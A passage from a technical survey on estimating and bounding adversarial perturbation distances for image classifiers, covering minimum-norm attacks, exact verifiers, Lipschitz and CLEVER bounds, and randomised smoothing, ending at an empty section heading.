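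The method needs a different length term for L-infinity, because the gradient of that norm acts only on the largest entry of δ. The optimiser reduces that entry while another one grows, and the search alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every entry above a limit τ. They start with τ = 1 and multiply it by 0.9 each time the search brings all entries below it. Because τ falls by a tenth at each step, the result can be up to 11% above the level at which the search fails. Their version for minimising the number of altered pixels runs the L2 attack repeatedly and each time freezes the pixel that contributes least.

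The binary search makes the penalty method require many gradient computations. With nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each, Rony and colleagues counted an average of 36,009 on CIFAR-10, even though the program stopped early when it made no more progress. Carlini and Wagner also suggest repeating the search from random points around the image, no farther away than the closest adversarial example so far. This makes the search less likely to end in a bad local minimum but multiplies the number of gradient computations.

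### Walking along the boundary

An attack can do without the weight c if it stays on the boundary and moves along it towards the image. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from an image that already has another label, which may be far from the original. In their experiments this was the closest image in the data that the network labelled differently. A binary search of at most ten steps along the line between the two images finds a first boundary point. From there, each step s from the current point z solves a small optimisation problem:

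minimise ‖z + s − x‖ subject to b·s = −g(z) and ‖s‖₂ ≤ r, with every value of z + s between 0 and 1.

Here g is the logit gap and b is its gradient at z. The first condition keeps the new point on the linearised boundary. The second limits the step to a trust region, the neighbourhood in which the linear approximation is assumed to hold. The method, usually called the Brendel–Bethge attack, works when distance is measured by L1, L2, L-infinity or the number of altered values.

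The earlier ellipse example shows why the step needs a limit. DeepFool ended at (1.96, 0.20), 2.08 from the image at (3, 2), while the nearest boundary point was 1.96 away. Brendel and colleagues note that a search can start from another attack's output, so suppose it starts from DeepFool's point. The tangent to the ellipse there comes closest to the image at (1.48, 1.38), but a step to that point would land far outside the ellipse, where the logit gap is 5.8. If r limits the step to 0.3, it ends at (1.85, 0.48), where the gap is only 0.3 and the next linearisation can correct it. A very small r keeps this error small but requires many steps.

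The walk has an advantage because it uses gradients at the boundary, where Brendel and colleagues expect them to be most reliable. Near the original image, the gradient of a defended network can be almost zero or point in a useless direction. On a digit network with adversarial training, the median L2 distance was 3.24 with the Carlini–Wagner attack and 1.15 with the Brendel–Bethge attack. On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, the medians were almost equal, at 0.75 and 0.72, so the advantage depends on the network.

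The walk usually ends after a fixed number of steps, and the result depends on where it started. If the other label occupies several separate regions, a walk that starts on the edge of one isn't directed toward the others. Brendel and colleagues therefore ran each attack five times per setting.

Croce and Hein's attack, called the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, also follows the boundary but starts at the image itself. Like DeepFool, it linearises the logit gaps and chooses the class with the nearest linearised boundary. It then computes two points on that linearised boundary, P(z), the one closest to the current point, and P(x), the one closest to the original image. The next point is a mixture of the two:

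z_new = (1 − α) · P(z) + α · P(x)

Croce and Hein calculate α from two distances to the linearised boundary, that of the current point z and that of the original image. They divide the first by the sum of the two and cap the result at 0.1 for small images. When z is very close to the boundary, α is nearly zero. This makes sense because the linear approximation is made at z and may be poor far from it. The attack also lengthens the steps slightly, by 5% in the experiments on small images, to get across the boundary.

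Once the label has changed, FAB moves the point a tenth of the way back toward the original image and continues from there. After the last iteration, it takes three interpolation steps along the line between the best adversarial example and the original to find where the line crosses the boundary.

In the ellipse example, without the extra 5%, the mixture rule first reaches the boundary at a distance of 2.02 from the image, compared with 2.08 for DeepFool. A backward step and a new approach reduce the distance to 1.99, and a second round reduces it to 1.98. The true distance is 1.96.

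FAB works for L1, L2 and L-infinity distances. Each iteration takes two forward passes through the network and one backward pass, which must compute a gradient for every class. The attack has no step size, and multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change its result, because it only uses ratios of logit gaps to their gradients. It can still get stuck in a local minimum, or move toward the wrong class when its linear estimates misrank the classes. Croce and Hein therefore restart it from random points half as far from the original input as the best adversarial example so far.

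### Shrinking and growing the radius

Rony and colleagues deal with direction and length separately. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), keeps the perturbation at a set length, the radius, and changes the radius according to a simple rule. It starts with no perturbation and a radius of 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current altered image, rescale it to a chosen step length, and add it to the perturbation.
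2. If the current image has a new label, multiply the radius by 1 − γ. If not, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the perturbation so that its L2 length equals the new radius, then cut off any pixel values outside the permitted range.

Rony and colleagues use γ = 0.05 and reduce the step length gradually from 1 to 0.01. The search ends after a fixed number of iterations, usually between 100 and 1,000, and returns the shortest perturbation that changed the label.

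The following trace uses invented numbers, with a true distance of 0.90. The third column gives the distance to the boundary along the perturbation's current direction, which the attack never computes. This distance falls because the gradient steps turn the perturbation towards the nearest boundary point. The first radius is 1.05 because the unaltered image still has its original label.

| Step | Radius | Boundary in this direction | Label | Shortest success so far |
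|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | 1.020 | new | 1.050 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.970 | new | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0.948 | 0.955 | old | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.995 | 0.935 | new | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.945 | 0.925 | new | 0.945 |

After five steps the estimate is 0.945, which is 5% too high. The next radius, 0.898, is below the true distance, so the label cannot change and the radius has to grow again.

Once the direction stops changing, the radius rises and falls around the distance to the boundary. One increase and one decrease together multiply the radius by (1 + γ)(1 − γ), or 0.9975, so the attack tests the boundary in steps of 0.25%. This precision applies only to the current direction. If the search has settled at a local minimum, the attack measures the distance to that minimum very accurately but still overestimates the true distance.

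The number of iterations also limits how small the estimated distance can be. Rony and colleagues chose γ so that 100 decreases in a row bring the radius down to about 0.006, roughly the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. With only 20 iterations, the radius could not fall below 0.36, so the search would overestimate the distance for any image closer to the boundary than that.

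DDN needs one gradient per iteration. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 iterations took 4.7 seconds and gave an average distance of 0.150, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took half an hour and gave 0.154. On handwritten digits, DDN's average distance was 4% longer than the Carlini–Wagner attack's. DDN also rounded the pixel values to the 256 levels of an image file at every iteration, so its distances are for images that could be saved.

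DDN works only for L2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to L1, L-infinity and the number of altered values. Its attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), shortens a perturbation that is longer than the radius but does not stretch a shorter one. Pintor and colleagues argue that constant stretching hinders the search under norms other than L2, especially those that favour changes to a few pixel values.

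FMN also chooses the radius differently. Until it finds a first adversarial example, it sets

radius = current length of δ + logit gap / dual norm of the gap's gradient,

which is the linear estimate of where the boundary lies. After that, it shrinks or grows the radius by a factor 1 − γ or 1 + γ, as DDN does, but γ itself falls during the run, from 0.05 or 0.3 to 0.0001. The swings around the boundary therefore get smaller. After a success, the radius can't exceed the length of the best perturbation so far. FMN uses the logit gap instead of cross-entropy and can start either from the image or from an image with another label.

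The linear estimate helps when the gradient at the image is informative, but if it is close to zero, the first radius can be very large. On one heavily defended digit network, FMN's median L2 distance was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for DDN. Pintor and colleagues suspect that flat regions and noisy gradients around the original images disrupted FMN's first steps.

### Distances from fixed-budget attacks

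Projected gradient descent (PGD), probably the most common attack in robustness tests, searches for a perturbation of size at most ε that makes the network's loss as large as possible, rather than for a short perturbation. Each iteration takes a step that increases the loss, then moves the point back into the ball of radius ε around the image if it has left it. For L-infinity, the step changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. For L2, the step follows the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length. The result for each image is only whether PGD found a new label within ε.

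One way to get a distance from PGD is to run it with many budgets and keep the smallest one that succeeds. Carlini and Wagner did this with the iterative gradient sign method, a close relative of PGD for L-infinity. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target class for each image, the average distance was 0.0078, shorter than the 0.0092 from their own L-infinity attack. The method can therefore give good estimates, but it needs a separate run for every budget, and the spacing of the budgets limits its precision.

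A binary search needs fewer runs. Ten halvings of the interval from 0 to 1 narrow it to about 0.001. But it assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget will succeed at every larger one. A larger ball does contain every adversarial example in a smaller one, but the attack may still miss them. Suppose the true distance is 0.40 and PGD happens to fail at 0.50. The search then tries 0.75 and never goes back below 0.50, so its result is at least 25% too high, even though a run at 0.45 might have succeeded.

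Early stopping needs even less computation. The attack takes small steps from the image, stops at the first label change and records the length of the perturbation. The step size limits the precision of this estimate. In the example with three classes, the L-infinity distance to class 3 is 0.80, but an attack that moves towards class 3 in steps of 0.3 stops at 0.90.

But even with small steps, a search can miss the nearest boundary point. On the ellipse, a search with extremely small L2 steps follows the gradient to (1.90, 0.32) and stops there, at a distance of 2.01 instead of 1.96. The distance found by an early-stopped run like this depends mostly on the route it took. If the budget is just above 1.96, however, PGD can reach the edge of the ball and then slide around it until it finds the nearest point of the ellipse. A search over budgets would therefore give almost exactly the right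 distance, because it tests whether a shorter perturbation is enough.

PGD usually uses cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with very large logits. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the network still classified 90.2% of images correctly under PGD, but only 0.3% under FAB. Dividing all the logits by a million, which doesn't change any distance, reduced the PGD figure to 12.9%. On the original network, PGD would have greatly overestimated almost every distance. The step size can also cause large errors.

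In 2026, Scionis and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, to search for the smallest perturbation in a single run. Their attack, APGD_min, sets a separate radius for each image, starting from a linear estimate of the boundary. Like FMN, it shrinks the radius after a success and expands it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At set points in the run, the attack can also halve the step size and continue from the best adversarial example so far. The attack works with the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

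### The cost of a search

Pintor and colleagues compared how much computation five attacks needed by counting queries, meaning forward passes through the network. The table gives the number of queries each attack needed to come within 10% of the result it reached after 1,000 queries. The figures are for untargeted L2 attacks on two adversarially trained networks.

| Attack | Norms | Queries, CIFAR-10 | Queries, digits | Milliseconds per query, CIFAR-10 |
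|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | L2, L-infinity, count | 67 | 799 | 26 |
| Brendel–Bethge | L1, L2, L-infinity, count | 22 | 24 | 27 |
| FAB | L1, L2, L-infinity | 18 | 60 | 84 |
| DDN | L2 | 13 | 136 | 24 |
| FMN | L1, L2, L-infinity, count | 28 | 94 | 25 |

Each FAB query takes three times as long as a query from the other attacks because FAB computes gradients for all ten classes. The number of queries also depends on the norm. For L1 on the same CIFAR-10 network, the Brendel–Bethge attack needed 674 queries, compared with 48 for FMN.

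An attack can settle quickly on a poor estimate, so a low count in the table doesn't mean that the estimate is accurate. The attack's settings can make a large difference. Pintor and colleagues first ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the shortest perturbation. They then used a single choice of settings for all images. On the CIFAR-10 network, this raised the median L2 distance from 0.67 to 0.86 for the Carlini–Wagner attack and from 0.63 to 0.86 for Brendel–Bethge, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DDN and from 0.61 to 0.67 for FMN. Some increase is natural, because a single choice of settings rarely matches the best of many runs. Even so, two papers could report medians that differ by a quarter for the same network and attack.

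PGD is slow when an evaluation covers many budgets. In Croce and Hein's experiments, 100 restarts of PGD at five L2 or L-infinity budgets took almost nine hours for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. FAB took under three and a half hours with the same number of restarts, and the distances it finds cover every budget. The PGD figure doesn't include the time that could be saved by skipping images already broken at a smaller budget.

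### Targeted and untargeted runs

An untargeted run accepts any new label, whereas a targeted run looks for one chosen label, and the distances they find can differ greatly. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found an average L2 distance of 0.17 when they kept the easiest target for each image, 0.33 for a random target and 0.51 for the hardest.

Running the attack once for each target class and keeping the smallest result can give a shorter distance than one untargeted run, because an untargeted search may not approach the nearest class. The Carlini–Wagner, Brendel–Bethge and FMN attacks usually follow the logit gap to the current runner-up, which may be farther away than another class.

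In the example with three classes, the image is (2, 1), the runner-up is class 2 and the nearest class is class 3. The untargeted penalty at first depends only on the gap to class 2, which is half the first pixel's value, so the penalty method lowers the first pixel to 2 − c/4 and leaves the label unchanged. Class 3 becomes the runner-up only when the first pixel falls below 0.8, which requires c to be above 4.8. A run that targets class 3 succeeds once c reaches 0.62. The binary search over c would eventually find class 3 here, at the correct distance of 1.11, but in a CNN a weight eight times larger than necessary could lead the search to a worse local minimum.

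Each target also gives the search a different route, so targeted runs work partly like restarts. Croce and Hein's targeted version of FAB moves towards one class at a time, starting with the classes that have the highest logits. It needs the gradient of only one logit gap per step, which makes it practical for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The targeted version almost always found more adversarial examples within a given budget than the ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the ordinary version was almost always better on handwritten digits.

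The benefit of targeted runs also depends on the norm. Scionis and colleagues had a program divide 12,000 queries (here counting forward and backward passes) among several attacks, adding queries where each one improved the results most. For L2, the program gave 4,700 queries to targeted runs. It gave them 100 for L-infinity and none for L1, and used most of the queries for random restarts instead. This division came from 17 networks, nearly all adversarially trained, and might be different for ordinary networks.

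A source-target matrix requires targeted attacks that succeed only when the network outputs the chosen label. The Carlini–Wagner, Brendel–Bethge, DDN and FMN attacks can meet this requirement. The targeted version of FAB cannot, because any wrong label counts as success, as it does in the targeted runs of Scionis and colleagues. With many classes, even the smallest distance from targeted runs may not be to the nearest class if some classes were never targeted. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 random targets per image, so there is about a 90% chance that they missed the nearest class.

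## How can the true distance be found or bounded from below?

Proving a lower bound on the distance requires showing that no shorter perturbation changes the network's prediction. Verifiers, programs that search for such proofs, can find the exact distance for small CNNs. Lower bounds that take less computation exist for larger networks, but they tend to be loose, and two popular methods do not give a proven bound on the network's own distance.

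### Why the exact problem is hard

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any perturbation of an image within a given radius changes the label a ReLU network assigns. This holds for L-infinity and the other Lp norms, with or without a target class. The problem is in NP because one can check a "yes" answer quickly, by running the network once on the altered image. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

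The proof works because a ReLU network can compute logical formulas. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a formula true, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". To turn this into a question about adversarial examples, the proof represents each variable by a pixel, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause above, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more ReLU units for each pixel p compute max(p, 0) − max(2p − 1, 0), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. The sum of all the clause and pixel terms is the logit of a class "unsolved", and the logit of a class "solved" is always 0.

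If the starting image has every pixel at 0.5, an L-infinity change of up to 0.5 can reach every possible image. The label can then change to "solved" only if the formula has a solution (counting ties as a change, as before). A fast exact method for adversarial distances would therefore solve every such formula. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 test networks that encode random formulas in much the same way. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the organisers know in advance which ones, so they can catch faulty verifiers.

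Proving that no adversarial example exists within a given radius is coNP-complete. Nobody knows a general way to write such proofs that always keeps them short.

These results are about the worst case. Marro and Lombardi choose the networks their proof needs, without considering how likely training is to produce them. The theorem doesn't rule out quick proofs for a particular trained CNN, and for some CNNs the proofs are quick.

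### Turning a network into linear constraints

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents a verifier called MIPVerify. It rewrites the search for the smallest perturbation as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers. Linear layers and the shortcut connections of residual networks become linear equations, but ReLU units are harder to encode.

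Let z be the input of a ReLU unit and y = max(z, 0) its output, and suppose z must lie between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit can be on or off. MIPVerify then adds a variable a, which is either 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ u · a,  y ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

The constraints allow the unit only two states. If a = 0, the second and third constraints force y to be 0, and the first then requires z to be at most 0, so the unit is off. If a = 1, the first and last constraints force y to equal z, and the second requires z to be at least 0, so the unit is on.

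The full program contains these constraints for every such unit, the pixel-range constraint, and the condition that some other logit is at least as high as the original label's. For L-infinity, the program minimises one extra variable t, and each pixel value may change by at most t. L1 needs one extra variable for each pixel value, and L2 makes the objective quadratic. None of the three norms adds 0-or-1 variables, but max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several values, do.

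For example, in the earlier one-pixel network, the pixel p starts at 0 and the logit gap is 2 − p − 3·max(0, p − 1). If an attack has already changed the label at p = 2, only values between −2 and 2 matter, so the input of the ReLU unit, p − 1, lies between −3 and 1. With a = 0, the pixel is at most 1 and the gap is 2 − p, which doesn't reach zero in that range. With a = 1, the gap is 5 − 4p, which reaches zero at p = 1.25. Since there are no other cases, the distance is exactly 1.25.

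A CNN has far too many units for a solver to try every combination of 0s and 1s. The usual method, branch and bound, starts by letting each binary variable take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is much easier to solve. It allows everything the real network can do and more, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true distance. In the example, the relaxed minimum is 0.29. The solver then picks one variable, fixes it at 0 and at 1, and solves the relaxed problem for each case. It drops any case whose lower bound is above the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, and it stops when the overall lower bound and that distance agree within a small tolerance. If it runs out of time, it still has a valid lower bound.

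The tightness of the bounds l and u matters a great deal, and a good attack can shorten the proof by tightening them. If the attack in the example had found p = 1.25 instead of 2, the input of the ReLU unit would lie between −2.25 and 0.25. The relaxed problem would then give 1.25, and there would be no need to split into cases.

### Why the cost follows the undecided units

MIPVerify calculates l and u before the main search. It first uses interval arithmetic, which passes the range of each pixel value through the network layer by layer. This is fast but gives wide ranges. For units that could still be either on or off, it then solves small linear programs to narrow the range. If u is 0 or less, the unit is always off and y is 0. If l is 0 or more, the unit is always on and y equals z. Only the units that are still undecided need a 0-or-1 variable.

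The k undecided units can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives MIPVerify's complexity as exponential in k. The solver can also discard a class if the highest value its logit can reach is below the lowest value another class's logit can reach. Tjeng and colleagues measured both effects on handwritten digits with an L-infinity radius of 0.1. "Certified training" here means training that minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

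| Network | ReLU units | Undecided units | Classes ruled out | Seconds per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Small CNN, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 |
| Large CNN, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 |
| Fully connected, certified training | 500 | 298 | 0.0 | 312 |

The two small CNNs have the same architecture, yet one took almost 40 times as long as the other. The slowest network was the one with only 500 units. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a network is solvable.

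A larger search region also makes the solver slower. When Tjeng and colleagues calculated l and u for all possible images instead of only those within the radius, the average number of subproblems for the first network in the table rose from 1.9 to 650, and the time per digit rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. An image far from the boundary needs a large search region, in which more units are undecided. The images that a solver fails to finish therefore probably tend to be the ones with long distances, rather than a random sample.

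One can find the distance by binary search instead of direct minimisation, using a verifier to check whether each radius contains an adversarial example. If the verifier is guaranteed to find any adversarial example that exists, given enough time, the search can't go wrong by missing one, as it can with PGD.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Given enough time, a complete verifier returns either an adversarial example in a given region or a proof that there is none. The annual VNN-COMP competition compares such programs on equal-cost hardware. Its 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with linear bound propagation, which runs well on graphics processors. Linear bound propagation encloses the output of each unit between two linear functions and carries these through the layers to get a lower limit on the logit gap over the whole region. If this limit is positive, no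 perturbation in the region changes the label. If not, the program splits an undecided ReLU unit into its on and off cases and computes the limit again for each.

The clearest figures for CNNs come from one of the competition's benchmarks. Its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on six CNN-7 networks, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Two of the networks classify TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, and the other four classify CIFAR-10. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (about 5%) ran out of time. The highest timeout rate was 14.3%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network with an L-infinity radius of 2/255. The narrower version of the same network had a rate of 6.6%.

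These are good results, but the networks are unusually favourable cases. All six went through certified training, and ordinary CNNs would probably leave more units undecided. Certified training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and the two CIFAR-10 networks for a radius of 8/255 classified only 57% and 58% of them correctly. Each check covers a single radius, so finding a distance to three decimal places would take about ten checks or a direct minimisation.

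The competition also includes larger networks, such as residual networks for CIFAR-100 with up to 19 convolutional layers, and VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters. VGG-16 had only 18 checks, and some of them allowed just one pixel to change. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, but almost a third of the track's checks were for tiny networks that classify sentences, so the total is weak evidence of how well it handles CNNs.

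Even when a proof finishes, the "exact" distance it gives is exact only up to rounding, and only if the solver works correctly. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round after every operation. An image very close to the boundary can therefore get different labels from different software, as Ladner and colleagues point out. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks with hidden behaviour that depends on how the computer does its arithmetic, which MIPVerify failed to detect. Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, although the winner gave only one.

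### Dividing the logit gap by the largest slope

When the full search takes too long, a relaxed version of the problem can still give a lower bound on the true distance, but a less precise one. Tjeng and colleagues compared several such bounds with exact targeted distances for 100 images of digits. In L-infinity, even the best bound averaged less than half the true distance, and the gap grew with network depth. All the networks tested were small.

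Another kind of lower bound uses only the logit gap and how fast it can change. Suppose that no change to the image alters the gap g by more than L times the size of the change. The smallest such L is the gap's Lipschitz constant. Since a perturbation has to reduce the gap from g(x) to zero, it must have a size of at least g(x)/L:

adversarial distance ≥ logit gap / largest slope.

With several classes, one calculates this for each gap and keeps the smallest result. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the gap the margin and credit Tsuzuku and co-workers with linking it to the provable distance.

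The formula divides the gap by L, its largest slope anywhere, measured in the dual norm, rather than by its slope at the image, as the one-step estimate from the linear approximation does. Using the largest slope guarantees that the result is no greater than the true distance. In the one-pixel network, the gap at the image is 2 and the largest slope is 4, so the Lipschitz bound is 2/4 = 0.5, well below the true distance of 1.25.

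Considering only slopes near the image can improve the bound. If L is the largest slope within a radius R, the distance is at least g(x)/L or R, whichever is smaller. With R = 1, the largest slope in the example is 1, so g(x)/L is 2 and the bound is 1.0, twice the global bound.

L is hard to find. A simple method is to find the greatest factor by which each layer can stretch a change and multiply the factors together. ReLU never stretches a change, so its factor is 1. The product is a valid upper limit on the slope, but it is usually far too high, because the next layer rarely applies its own maximum stretch to the change that the previous layer stretched most. If the true stretch in each of ten layers is two thirds of that layer's maximum, the product is about 58 times too high (1.5¹⁰), and the bound on the distance is too low by the same factor. Zhang and colleagues call numerical bounds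 of this kind vacuous for standard pretrained networks.

One solution is to build networks whose Lipschitz constant is small by design, though this reduces their accuracy somewhat. It gives useful bounds for those networks but doesn't help with an existing CNN. Another is to estimate the slope near each image from a few points. Zhang and colleagues warn that this estimate can be too low for the guarantee to hold, and there is no way to tell from the result when this has happened.

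### CLEVER estimates the slope from random samples

The best-known method for estimating L is CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, which Weng and co-workers proposed in 2018. As Siedel and colleagues describe it, the method has five steps:

1. Choose random points within a fixed radius of the image and divide them into batches.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit gap at every point, and its norm.
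3. Keep the largest norm in each batch.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution comes from extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in random samples, and it has a highest possible value.
5. Take that highest value as L, and divide the logit gap by it.

The fit is meant to correct for the sample probably missing the steepest point. This works if the slopes in the sample are a good guide to the slopes elsewhere, but nothing guarantees that they are. If the estimate of L is too low, the CLEVER score is too high and may exceed the true distance, so the score is only an estimate of a lower bound.

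Random points are also a poor way to explore the directions that matter to an attack. A random point within an L-infinity radius of a CIFAR-10 image differs from it by a random amount, up or down, in each of the 3,072 values, and the effects on the logit gap mostly cancel out. If the gap is linear and all its weights have the same magnitude, a typical random point changes the gap by only 1% as much as the worst perturbation does. Even the most extreme of half a million random points changes it by only about 5% as much. A network could therefore be smooth at nearly all of these points and still be steep along the path that an attack takes.

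In a 2018 note, Ian Goodfellow raised the related objection that gradient masking causes CLEVER to overestimate the size of adversarial perturbations. Gradient masking means that a network's gradients are uninformative even though small adversarial perturbations exist. In an extreme case, a network first rounds every pixel value to a coarse grid. Small movements between the grid's thresholds change nothing, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point. CLEVER would estimate L as zero and the distance as infinite, although crossing one threshold might be enough to change the label. The same problem can arise when the Lipschitz constant is finite. Rounding has no finite constant, so CLEVER arguably doesn't apply to it, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp makes the constant finite, and the random points will still miss the ramps if these are narrow enough.

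### How often does CLEVER fail?

Siedel and colleagues tested CLEVER on 500 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they had an upper bound on the true distance, the smaller of the distances found by two attacks. A CLEVER score above this value can't be a lower bound on the true distance.

The experiment used three wide residual networks. The first had standard training. The second, labelled robust in the paper, was also trained on images with random distortions and noise. The third had adversarial training. On the standard network, with L2 distance and five points in each of five batches, the score was above the attack's distance for 37% of the images. This fell to 26% with 20 points in each of ten batches, 20% with 100 points in each of 50 batches, and 15% with the original settings of 1,024 points in each of 500 batches. The calculation took 18.5 hours with the original settings, compared with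 15 minutes for the smallest sample. The table shows the results for the original settings.

| Network | Norm | Mean attack distance | Mean CLEVER score | Scores above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | L2 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Robust | L2 | 0.305 | 0.161 | 17% |
| Adversarial training | L2 | 1.778 | 0.402 | 14% |
| Standard | L-infinity | 0.0052 | 0.0042 | about 15% |
| Robust | L-infinity | 0.0102 | 0.0128 | 54% |

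For the robust network in L-infinity, the average "lower bound" is 25% above the average upper bound. The percentages in the last column are minimum failure rates, because the attack's distance may be longer than the true distance, and a score just below the attack's distance can then still be too high.

Siedel and colleagues suggest that CLEVER's random sampling explains the robust network's results. The network learned to cope with random noise, so the points CLEVER samples may be just those where it is smooth. The network is still vulnerable to perturbations that are not random.

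At other times the score is much too low to be useful. In L1, the standard network had a mean attack distance of 3.66 but a mean score of only 0.18, and many images scored zero. The sampling radius may be partly responsible. Siedel and colleagues used the largest attack distance of any image as the radius for all of them, so for most images the samples included steep places far beyond the nearest boundary. They suggest using each image's own attack distance instead.

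Because CLEVER's scores are too high in some cases and too low in others, they also distort comparisons between networks. In L-infinity, the robust network's mean attack distance is twice the standard network's, but its mean score is three times as high. In L2, adversarial training increases the attack distance 12-fold but the score only 4.5-fold. Comparisons between classes could be distorted in the same way if the network is smoother under random noise for some classes than for others.

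### What a smoothing certificate applies to

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees even for very large networks, but does so by creating a new classifier. As Zhang and colleagues explain, this classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. One prediction takes hundreds or thousands of runs.

The vote gives a guaranteed radius because moving the image moves the cloud of noisy copies with it. If the movement is short compared with σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. If 90% of the copies are labelled "cat", for example, this overlap guarantees for any network that "cat" keeps more than half the votes under every L2 change shorter than about 1.05σ. Cohen and co-workers derived a stronger radius, which Zhang and colleagues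 describe as the strongest known for L2. In practice the share of votes is estimated from a finite sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

This radius is a lower bound on the adversarial distance of the smoothed classifier, not of the original network. For example, suppose a classifier of one-pixel images gives label A everywhere except between 0.10 and 0.11, where it gives B. For an image at 0, the adversarial distance is 0.10. With σ = 0.5, less than 1% of the noisy copies of any image fall in that band. The smoothed classifier therefore always gives A, and its adversarial distance is infinite.

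The two classifiers can differ just as much for photographs. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 length of about 14. This is almost 100 times the mean distance of 0.146 that Siedel and colleagues found for their standard network, so the votes come from points far beyond the nearest boundary. If 90% of them agree, the certified radius is at least 0.26, but the original network may still have an adversarial example at a distance of 0.15. Researchers who compare groups of images by their certified radii are comparing distances for the smoothed classifier.

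## How close do attacks come to the true distance in small networks?

If a network is small enough for an exact solver to find the true distances, one can run an attack on the same images and measure how far its distances exceed the true ones. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this with one attack and two small networks in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). Marro and Lombardi later did it with seven attacks and 18 networks. The shortest distance found by any of the seven attacks was on average 2% to 4% too long, while the distances found by the better single attacks were mostly 10% to 20% too long.

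### An early test with 90 targeted distances

Carlini and colleagues trained a fully connected network on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units, and its accuracy was 97%. They also used adversarial training on a second network with the same layers. For ten images, they targeted each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 distances per network and norm. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, adapted to L-infinity and L1, and then used the solver Reluplex to look for shorter perturbations. A binary search over the radius narrowed each distance to within 0.001.

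In L-infinity, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the standard network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. In both networks, the attack's distances were within 11.6% of the true ones on average. In L1, Reluplex finished 64 searches on the adversarially trained network, with an average difference of 6.3%, but only six on the standard network. The L-infinity figure for the standard network is rather coarse because the average true distance was only 0.038 and the solver's tolerance was almost 3% of that.

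Some individual errors were much larger. In many cases, the closest adversarial example was 30% or 40% nearer than the one the attack found, so the attack had overestimated the distance by 43% to 67%. Carlini and colleagues attribute these errors to local minima. When they started the search with a small step towards the true closest point, gradient descent reached that point, but random first steps helped little.

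When the attack did badly on one target, it often did badly on the same image's other targets too, so averaging over targets doesn't remove this kind of error. For one image of a 9 in the adversarially trained network, the solver's results were 21% to 47% better than the attack's, depending on the target.

The attack measured the effect of adversarial training well. For the 35 L-infinity distances that Reluplex solved in both networks, the true average rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the attack's average rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. But this effect is very large, and an error of 12% could easily hide a small one.

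### Eighteen networks and seven attacks

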